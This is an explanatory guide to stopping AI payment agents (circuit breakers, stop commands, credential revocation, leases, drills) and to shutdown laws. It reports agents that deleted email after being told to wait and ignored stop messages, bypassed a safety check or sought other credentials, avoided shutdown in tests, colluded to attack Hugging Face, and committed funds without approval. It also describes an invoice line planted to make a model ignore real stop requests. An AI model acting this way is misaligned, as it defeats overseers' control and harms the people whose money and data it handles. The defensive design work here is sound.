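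The company can test its limits on last year's payments before switching the breaker on. The test might show that the company pays many invoices in one batch on Fridays, which would trip an hourly cap every week. It might also show that a duplicate check based only on supplier and amount would stop the monthly rent. Adding the invoice number fixes that, but the check would then miss a bill a supplier sent twice under different numbers.

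Limits also need revising as the business changes. ESMA expects trading firms to record how often each control trips and to use those figures when they review the control. A limit that has never tripped may be too high to catch anything, while one that trips every week may be too low, and staff will probably learn to reset it without checking why it tripped.

Separate breakers reduce the damage from a false trip. If duplicate invoices from one supplier trip a breaker for that supplier only, the company can still pay everyone else. The spending cap should still cover all payments, since a fault may affect many suppliers at once.

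### Who may reset the breaker

A named person who understands the payments should reset the breaker, preferably someone other than the person waiting for the blocked payment. EU trading rules separate these roles when a firm wants to submit a blocked order anyway. Under Article 15 of the 2017 regulation, the risk management function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it. The exception must be temporary and apply to one specific trade.

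Raising the limit needs the same care as resetting the breaker. FINRA's *Market Access*, published by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms that had no procedures for changing their limits during the day, including getting approval, recording the reason, and making sure that a temporary limit returned to its old value. A payment harness can automate the last step by giving every increase an expiry time.

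The reviewer should find the cause before closing the breaker. In October 2011, ten months before its router failed, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but didn't broadly consider whether its controls could prevent erroneous orders from other systems.

The agent must not be able to reset the breaker or change its limits. An agent pursuing a task may treat the breaker as an obstacle. In examples that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, one agent retried after a failed safety check with an option that skipped the check, and another began searching for other credentials after a login error. An attacker who took control of the agent would also try to reset the breaker first. US trading rules similarly keep controls away from the party they restrain. The SEC requires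 the broker to have "direct and exclusive" control of them, even when a customer is sending the orders.

Even when the agent can't use the reset command, it may get a fresh allowance by starting a new session or handing the work to a second agent if the harness counts separately for each session. The harness should keep one count per company bank account, across all agents. It should also store the breaker's state on disk, so that restarting the program doesn't reset a tripped breaker.

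## Stopping an agent that ignores stop commands

A circuit breaker reacts only to what it measures. If an agent goes wrong in some other way, such as signing a contract on bad terms, a person has to notice and stop it. The quickest way to try is usually to send a message in the chat where the agent got its task. In February 2026, a safety director at Meta messaged an agent to stop deleting her email, but it kept going.

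### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had given it access to her inbox. Most of the detail comes from her own posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway.

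At 6:00 pm, Yue messaged the agent from her phone to ask what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing every older email not on a list to keep. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," Yue wrote. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated incident summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she may have recovered many of them.

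Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary once the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once. She said the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omitted the instruction to wait. Her screenshots don't confirm this, because they show the commands and messages but not the summary. PC Gamer, which quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake", also questions whether the incident was real, mainly because she never tried the word "stop" on its own.

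Compaction would explain why the agent began deleting without permission, but it doesn't explain why the later messages failed, because Yue sent them while the deletions were under way. The more likely cause of that failure is how OpenClaw recognised stop commands.

### Which words counted as a stop

Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, OpenClaw's harness ended a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. An early FAQ, *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, written when the project was called Clawdbot, had told users to send "/stop". If Yue's copy used the six-word list, none of her messages matched it, and the harness passed them to the model as ordinary chat.

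The change added 14 phrases. Two of them match Yue's wording, so her case probably prompted it. The list has changed again since then, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*:

| Whole message | Six-word list | After the change | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | No | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes | Yes |
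| "Stop" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Wait" | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| "Please do not do that" | No | No | Not listed |

A copy of OpenClaw's later tests confirms the last row: adding "please" to "do not do that" leaves the agent running.

Requiring an exact phrase reduces accidental stops. With looser matching, "stop the weekly newsletter" would halt the agent when the user only wanted it to unsubscribe. But someone watching their inbox disappear is unlikely to remember which phrases are on the list. A stop button avoids this problem. OpenClaw's browser interface already had one, but Yue was using a chat app.

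### What happens to a stop message that reaches the model

A stop message that the harness doesn't recognise may have to wait for the agent's current tool calls to finish. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes this as the default for any message that arrives during a run, though the default may have been different in February. A comment in Yue's screenshots reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If one command ran that whole loop, a message waiting for it to finish would have reached the model only after the last deletion. The same would happen with a payment tool that works through 50 invoices in one call.

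A stop order can also drop out of the agent's context later, during compaction, just as an order to wait can. If a manager tells an agent on Monday to stop paying a supplier, and that order exists only in the conversation, the agent may resume payments by Thursday.

A stop command sent as a message can fail even when the model receives it, because the model processes it along with all the other text in its context. The model may finish the batch first, or treat the command as applying only to the last step. An attacker could plant a line in an invoice warning that someone will soon send a false stop request, so that the model ignores a real one. Some models have also acted to avoid shutdown in tests, so a kill switch must not depend on the model's cooperation.

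### Interrupting the run

The mildest stop that meets this requirement is an interrupt that the harness handles. The harness detects a button press or an exact command before any input reaches the model, then stops calling the model and blocks its remaining tool calls. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes the same principle in an assistant that people mention in chat threads, where a few exact words beginning with an exclamation mark run a fixed action instead of a normal model turn.

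In OpenClaw, "/stop" ends the current run, clears the follow-up messages queued for that session and stops any child agents the run has started. A session-wide stop cancels the queued work first, because ending the active run first could let the next job in the queue start.

An interrupt may not stop work that has already left the harness's control. In Khan's tests, payment tools kept running after a cancellation. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the manual for a different agent's emergency stop phrase, lists network requests already sent among the phrase's limitations. The motor-control library tl-elliptec has a similar problem. According to its documentation, *The stop() command*, the stop command skips the queue, but a move to a set position still runs to its end.

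OpenClaw's interrupt also doesn't end background processes that the agent started. To end one, users have to ask the agent to run a command that kills it, which again depends on the model complying when users have the most reason to doubt that it will.

### Ending the processes

The operating system can end a program without the model's cooperation. This stops the harness and anything running inside it, including a tool stuck in a loop. But an agent is often more than one program. It may have started child agents, put jobs in a queue that other machines read, or scheduled a task for the next morning. Many servers also restart a crashed program automatically.

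The person stopping the agent should first switch off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs, then empty the queues, then end the child agents and the main process. In any other order, one part may restart another. The person also needs a current list of everything the agent can start, which is hard to put together during an incident.

The stop commands can also be easy to confuse. According to the how-to site All Things How, "/stop" ends the current OpenClaw session, while a separate command typed on the computer ends the Gateway, the background program that runs the agents. The site suggests checking afterwards whether the Gateway still responds, because a second copy may be running.

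Ending every process on a machine doesn't stop someone who has copied the agent's credentials. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that a badly configured OpenClaw web page lets outsiders read every credential the agent uses. He found hundreds of such pages online. An attacker with the agent's bank credentials could keep making payments after the company has turned off the computer.

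### Revoking credentials and cutting the network

Revoking a credential works wherever the agent is running. Once the bank rejects the key, the original agent, its child agents and anyone who stole the key can no longer use it to send a payment. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions, separate from those of the person who launched it. This makes revocation easier, because if the agent shared a finance manager's login, revoking it would lock out the manager too.

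Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. Many services exchange a long-lived key for an access token that works for a limited time, often about an hour. Some check only the token's signature and expiry time, so a token issued just before the revocation keeps working until it expires. A browser that is already logged in may also stay logged in. The company also needs a separate credential for cancelling payments, one that the agent never had.

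Cutting an agent's network access stops it from using credentials that nobody remembered to revoke. A firewall rule can block all traffic from the agent's machine to banks, signing services and email. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that emergency controls may also need to break the link between an agent and the infrastructure running its model.

Blocking an agent's connection to its model stops it from choosing new actions, but a script it has already started can keep paying invoices. Blocking its connection to the bank stops it from paying, but it can keep looking for another route. Blocking both is safer, but it also blocks the bank's replies, so the company may not learn which of the last payments went through. A network block also can't stop a child agent running on another provider's servers or a transfer the agent has already scheduled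 with the bank.

### Asking the bank or the signing service to cancel

The measures above prevent new actions. To stop a payment or signature that has already gone out, the company has to ask someone else. With a bank transfer, success depends mainly on whether the payment has passed its commit point. Signing services usually let a sender void a document that is still waiting for someone's signature. Once the supplier has also signed, the contract has passed its commit point.

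A useful cancellation request identifies specific payments, so the adapter's log should be able to produce, on demand, a list of everything released since the first suspicious action. The list should include the bank's reference numbers and show pending payments first. It should also include scheduled payments, because they are the easiest to cancel but are easily forgotten.

In an emergency, it makes sense to start at the adapter, where a single stop flag blocks payments from every agent at once, even if some are still running. One person can then call the bank while another ends the processes and revokes the credentials. The call shouldn't wait until someone understands what went wrong, because some payments may pass their commit point in the meantime.

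### Abrupt and controlled stops

Stopping everything as fast as possible can leave its own mess. Machine designers have dealt with this for decades, since cutting the power to a heavy spinning part may leave it coasting when a motor could have braked it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which carry over to payment agents fairly well:

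| Category | On a machine | With a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | End the processes and block the credentials at once |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove power | Refuse new actions, finish and record the current one, then block the credentials |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials working |

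The standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, both of which cut power to the machine. By that test, a pause button that leaves the agent's bank access in place isn't a kill switch.

An abrupt stop does most harm when it lands in the middle of a payment. Suppose the adapter is paying a genuine $5,000 invoice:

1. The adapter records that it is starting the payment.
2. It sends the order to the bank.
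3. The bank accepts the order and debits the company.
4. The adapter marks the invoice as paid and saves the bank's reference.

If someone kills the adapter between steps 3 and 4, the bank has paid the invoice but the company's records don't show it. A clerk who sees the open invoice the next day may pay it again by hand. The idempotency key won't prevent the duplicate, because the clerk's payment doesn't carry it. With a contract, the supplier may receive a signed renewal that the company never files, and nobody enters the cancellation deadline in a calendar.

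The company can avoid most of this by giving the two components different stops. The agent gets a category 0 stop, since nothing valuable is lost if the model is interrupted partway through its output. The adapter gets a category 1 stop. It rejects new payments immediately but stays on for a few seconds to receive the bank's responses and finish its records. If the slowest payment takes eight seconds, a limit of ten seconds would be enough. After that, the adapter marks any unanswered payment as "unknown", and a person checks it against the bank's record before anyone retries it.

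If an attacker may have taken over the adapter, even ten seconds is too long to wait, so the company should cut everything immediately and accept the bookkeeping work. It should do the same when it wants to prevent the payment in progress and the adapter hasn't yet sent the order.

### Permission that runs out by itself

All of these stops depend on a command getting through, so they can fail if the connection is down when someone presses the switch. A lease avoids this problem because it is a short-term permission to act that expires unless renewed. Sherlock similarly recommends time-bound credentials so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity".

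For the payment agent, a separate program, which might be called the supervisor, renews the adapter's permission to release payments. When someone presses the kill switch, the supervisor stops renewing. The adapter needs no message, because silence is enough to halt it. The longest possible delay is

delay = R + D

where R is the time remaining on the lease when the person presses the switch and D is the longest time an action in flight can take to reach the bank.

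Take a 60-second lease and a payment tool that needs up to eight seconds, and suppose the connection to the adapter fails just before someone presses the switch:

- **10:00:00.** The supervisor renews the lease for 60 seconds.
- **10:00:05.** A finance manager presses the switch. The stop command never reaches the adapter, but the supervisor stops renewing.
- **10:00:59.** The adapter releases one more payment.
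- **10:01:00.** The lease expires, and the adapter refuses everything.
- **10:01:07.** The last payment arrives at the bank, 62 seconds after the manager pressed the switch.

With 55 seconds left on the lease, the formula gives a maximum of 63 seconds. The worst moment to press the switch is immediately after a renewal, which gives 68. For the looping agent from the circuit-breaker example, which pays $8,000 a minute, the length of the lease makes a great difference if there is no spending cap:

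| Lease | Longest delay | Most that could still reach the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 13 seconds | about $1,700 |
| 60 seconds | 68 seconds | about $9,100 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes 8 seconds | about $121,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 8 seconds | about $481,000 |

An hour-long cloud token is therefore a lease of sorts, but a poor one for an agent that pays this fast.

With a very short lease, such as five seconds, a brief network fault would halt payments. The usual remedy is to renew early. If the supervisor renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, the adapter can miss one renewal without stopping, and the lease will have between 40 and 60 seconds left when someone presses the switch. A longer supervisor failure would still stop all payments within a minute, because a lease has to fail closed.

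A lease gives this protection only if the agent can't renew it. The adapter must also check the lease for each payment, because a long batch checked only at the start could run well past the expiry. The adapter should measure time with a clock the agent can't set.

The supervisor's automatic renewals cover cases where someone presses the switch, but not cases where nobody is paying attention. For those, the company might add a second, longer lease that a named person must renew every working morning by confirming that the agent should keep running. If everyone forgets, or the person responsible has left the company, the agent stops within a day. Asking once a day is unlikely to cause much approval fatigue, although the person may start confirming out of habit.

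### What the UK's cyber security agency advises

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice isn't law, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately when someone detects or reports an incident. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes this as an emergency shutdown capability that organisations should maintain, so a company has to keep the switch working as its systems change.

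A supplier or the bank may be the first to notice a bad payment. The NCSC advises making it as easy as possible for third parties to tell whose agent they are dealing with. For a payment agent, that could mean including a contact number in its messages that reaches someone with access to the kill switch. An early warning left on a general enquiries line could go unanswered over a weekend.

Other parts of the NCSC's advice reduce how often anyone needs the switch. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that a business should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, from a person approving each step to no person at all, and strengthen the controls as autonomy grows. The business also shouldn't rely on the model's built-in safety features, and should always run the agent in a sandbox that controls which local and network resources it can reach.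 For higher-risk uses, DIGIT reports, the NCSC wants real-time monitoring and named individuals or groups responsible for the agent's activity. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in an agency statement that detection after an incident "will not be enough".

Joint guidance from several national agencies, hosted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, is much stricter. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can pay a $48,000 invoice on its own seems to fall outside that limit. Companies are deploying such agents anyway, so the NCSC's advice on stopping them is more useful in practice than advice not to deploy them.

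### Who may press the switch, and from where

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to shut down agents inside business software. The company whose money is at stake shouldn't have to wait for a vendor's support desk. If it rents the agent as a service, it should at least control the bank credential so that it can cut off payments itself. Lawmakers have proposed shutdown requirements for the most powerful AI systems, but a switch at the model's developer would be a clumsy way to stop one company's payments.

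Many people in the company should be able to stop the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. An unnecessary stop does little harm. If the invented company pays 30 invoices in an eight-hour day, halting the agent for an hour delays about four of them. Stopping the looping agent five minutes late could cost $40,000. So an accounts clerk who sees something odd should be free to press the switch without asking a manager. Professional Security quotes Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx as saying that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

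It also helps to decide in advance what happens when nobody is sure an alert is real. For its most severe monitoring alerts, OpenAI's rule is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to Gulf News. Pausing when in doubt suits payments, but waiting 30 minutes doesn't, because the looping agent could spend $240,000 in that time. A payment harness could pause first and let staff investigate afterwards.

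From her phone, Yue could message the agent but couldn't control it outside the chat. A phone switch for a payment agent should connect directly to the supervisor or the adapter and work even if the agent's computer has crashed. If the switch can only stop payments, it can have a simpler login than the payment system, because a thief with the phone could interrupt payments but couldn't take money. Restarting the agent should require the full login and a second person.

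Confirmation that the agent has stopped must also come from outside the agent. O'Reilly pointed out that someone who controls an OpenClaw installation can filter messages and change responses before the user sees them. A chat reply of "all tasks stopped" is therefore weak evidence. The adapter's refusals and the bank's own list of payments are much better evidence.

The agent should have no access to the kill switch's settings, just as it should have none to a circuit breaker's. GoClaw's emergency phrase can be disabled in its settings, so an agent with permission to edit its own configuration could turn the phrase off, perhaps accidentally while tidying up a file. The agent also should not be able to issue itself new credentials or start copies of itself under another account, since revoking the old credential would then do little to stop it.

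### Drills and measured time to halt

A company needs to test its kill switch to know whether it works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for organisations to run a "stand-down drill" before they give an agent any access to their systems. The drill checks that the agent has stopped working and lost its access after an order to stand down. The article also recommends testing agents in groups.

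An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the reason for testing agents in groups. About 1,200 research agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would misbehave, but it does show that a test of one agent can miss what several do together. In a payment system, an agent might hand its unpaid invoices to another agent before it stops.

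The number to measure is the total time from the first bad action to the last one that gets through:

time to halt = detection + decision + reaching the switch + taking effect

Software teams tend to measure only the last part, which may take a few milliseconds. In Yue's case, the delay was in reaching a control that worked. At least three minutes passed between her first message and her last, and she still had to get to the computer. At $8,000 a minute, three minutes would cost a company $24,000 after someone had noticed the problem.

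A drill for the invented company could use the fake bank from the earlier pause tests:

1. Start the agent with a full queue, two child agents, a background process and a job scheduled for ten minutes later.
2. Have the fake bank receive an obviously wrong payment, and note the time. Don't warn the staff on duty.
3. Let whoever notices stop the agent from wherever they are. Run some drills in the evening, when that person has only a phone.
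4. Record when the last order reaches the fake bank.
5. Try each of the agent's credentials, including any tokens it obtained before the stop. The services should reject them all.
6. Wait until the scheduled job's time has passed, and check that no new order has arrived.
7. Compare the company's records with the fake bank's, and look for payments that appear in only one of them.

Some drills should add a fault, such as a broken connection between the switch and the adapter. With the 60-second lease, the last order should then arrive no more than 68 seconds after someone presses the switch. If an order arrives later than that, the adapter is probably not checking the lease for every payment.

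The slowest drill matters more than the average, since a real incident may happen at the worst time. A few successful drills don't prove much, because a switch that fails one time in four would still pass ten independent drills in a row about 6% of the time. The company can automate the technical steps and run them hundreds of times, but a person still has to notice the problem and find the switch, so the company needs to repeat the drills that test this whenever staff or systems change.

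A drill should end with a restart, because restarting too hastily can undo the stop. Gulf News recommends deciding beforehand who may approve a restart, and warns that restarting before staff have checked unfinished transactions and scheduled work could let unresolved problems continue. For the payment agent, the approver should first check that the bank has reported the outcome of every payment marked "unknown". The agent should then restart with new credentials and an empty queue, and staff should re-add the old requests one by one.

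## What laws and official guidance require

None of the main AI laws and bills in the EU or the United States plainly requires a confirmation step or a kill switch for an agent that pays suppliers. The EU's requirements for human oversight and a means of stopping the system cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. US shutdown rules exist only as bills and recommendations, and they concern the largest models. Official guidance is more relevant to everyday agents, but it is voluntary.

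| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law in force, but this duty applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed | Companies that offer the largest models to others |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Proposed | Advanced models sold in the US |
| California's shutdown recommendations | Not binding, need legislation | Developers of large AI systems |
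| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that deploy agents |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. They need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

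For a payment agent, a safe state would presumably mean that no new payments go out and the records of earlier ones are complete. Stopping the adapter in a controlled way fits that better than stopping it abruptly. Article 14 sets no maximum time to halt and doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. Its closest requirement to advance approval is for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

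Under Article 26, the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior clerk who isn't allowed to reject a director's payment wouldn't meet that standard.

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery. Paying supplier invoices and ordering parts aren't listed, so many payment and purchasing agents may fall outside Article 14. An agent that also decides which consumers may buy on credit could be covered.

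The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The AI Act also lets authorities order the withdrawal of a high-risk system in certain circumstances. A legal article on Mondaq notes that this power is new and may be hard to use when the system runs outside the EU but causes harm inside it.

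### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a US bill, works further up the supply chain, on the companies that run the largest models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to:

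- stop a system's inference, the computation that produces its output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a listed risk
- shut the system down

The power to suspend one account would probably matter most to a business with an invoice agent. The model's supplier could cut off a hijacked agent without affecting its other customers, but the suspension wouldn't stop scripts the agent had already started.

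The bill has two size tests, and a company must meet both. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

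The bill would therefore not cover the invented company, which uses its agent only to pay its own invoices. It also would not cover a start-up that sells an invoice agent built on someone else's frontier model, unless the start-up earned $500 million a year from the agent.

Under a bill introduced by Reps. Lieu and Moran, Homeland Security could order a covered company to slow down or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill's text is somewhat broader than the response to catastrophic harm described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Only one of the four kinds of incident requires a minimum level of damage: unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million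 in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control, which includes pursuing an unintended goal against the operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context".

Under a literal reading, an agent's resistance to a finance manager's stop command might qualify as an incident if the agent ran on a large enough model. The model's developer might then have to report it within 15 days. A government shutdown over a $48,000 invoice is still very unlikely, since any order has to be proportionate to the incident.

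A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

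Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the shutdown rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, which is also the minimum yearly revenue for a company to be covered by the bill.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, but the bill may not cover that attack because it excludes incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in an internal OpenAI test involving an unreleased model. One could argue that the incident left the test when the agents reached another company's systems, but the bill would need clearer wording to settle the question.

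On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

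### Other shutdown proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US. Unlike H.R. 9917, it would let the company decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and that he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The Senate can still consider the bill through its ordinary process. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

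H.R. 9917 partly avoids Paul's problem because its size tests exclude most software, but the tests also exclude most of the agents that companies use to pay bills.

A third federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict AI development at a company whose actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on internal and external auditors, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

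California is a little further along, though it has no shutdown law either. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 told officials and outside experts to consider an emergency shutoff and report by 16 November. The order didn't require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

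The resulting recommendations would require developers of large systems to show that they can shut a model down, and would let state officials order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California could therefore act before any harm occurred, whereas H.R. 9917 requires an incident first. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect immediately.

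These recommendations won't be binding unless the state legislature passes them, and its members can propose new bills from 7 December. In the UK, one member of parliament has proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down a compromised AI system, or the data centre running it, if the system was likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life.

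### Guidance for everyday agents

Singapore's guidance fits a payment agent much better than any of these proposals. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action before the agent takes it, particularly if the action is high-stakes or irreversible. It also warns that people come to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while.

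A $48,000 payment to a changed account clearly calls for such a checkpoint, and a 12-month renewal probably does too. The company still has to decide where "high-stakes" begins, and it can start from the earlier break-even calculation. The UK NCSC's interim advice on the emergency stop is also non-binding. But ignoring guidance still carries legal risk, since a court may treat it as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

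In the US, the nearest counterpart is the Stop Rogue AI Act, another bipartisan bill. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Unlike the kill-switch bills, it concerns agents inside ordinary companies.

Many of those companies are not yet ready. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79% reported no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The exact figure deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor's survey, but even Kiteworks' earlier forecast of 60% would have meant that most organisations had no tested switch.

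### Arguments against mandatory switches and reviews

A government shutdown of a widely used model would also stop many businesses that had done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could break down overnight, and that using a switch too aggressively could do economic harm. This happened on a small scale in mid-2026, when the US government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Fable. According to Mondaq's article, Anthropic couldn't tell US users from others, so it had to cut off everyone.

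Supporters of a shutdown law can also cite this episode, because without a proper law the government used a blunt tool designed for something else. H.R. 9917 would make Homeland Security consider milder steps when it writes the rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. California's recommendations call for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

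None of this guarantees that an invoice agent keeps running, and its owner would probably get no compensation if it stopped. Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, let Anthropic suspend the service without liability if the law prohibits providing it. The agent's owner therefore needs a fallback. With 30 invoices a day, staff could probably pay by hand for a while, if someone still has a login and knows the process. Switching to another provider's model is faster, but the owner should repeat the pause and stop tests first, because the new model may request actions in different combinations.

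A second difficulty is that nobody can switch off every copy of a model. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks, so "you'd have to find all of it" first. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy on their own machine, and the developer can't stop it remotely. Mondaq counters that nearly all current AI runs in third-party data centres, where disconnecting users is fairly simple. That is a reasonable argument for a switch, but it gets weaker as capable models spread to private computers.

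The problem is manageable for payments. Even if the hypothetical company ran a downloaded model on its own server, it could still revoke the agent's bank credential without needing a law about frontier models.

Failures of required human review can be harder to notice. A company could meet a simple approval rule by employing someone to approve every request without checking it. Article 14 mentions the risk of over-reliance, and Article 26 requires competent overseers with real authority. But neither sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a regulator could find a trained reviewer, a clear screen and a working stop button at a company whose reviewers miss nearly every error.

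A better rule would keep the reviewer and also require evidence that the review works. Regulators could require companies to run the fake-request test described earlier and report the results. This would be a small burden on a payment team, and companies would find it harder to comply with just a signed training form.

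## When a missing control is a design defect

Even where no statute requires a confirmation step, a court may decide after an accident that a product without one was defective. The claimant would argue that the agent could take a dangerous action, that a feasible control would have prevented the harm, and that the developer left the control out. US courts have accepted that argument in some power tool cases and rejected it in others. No court appears to have held an AI agent defective for lacking a confirmation step or a kill switch, so lawyers have to reason by analogy.

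An incident from early 2026 illustrates what a design defect claim could look like. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A request for approval would very likely have stopped the deal, because he would have seen that he couldn't afford it.

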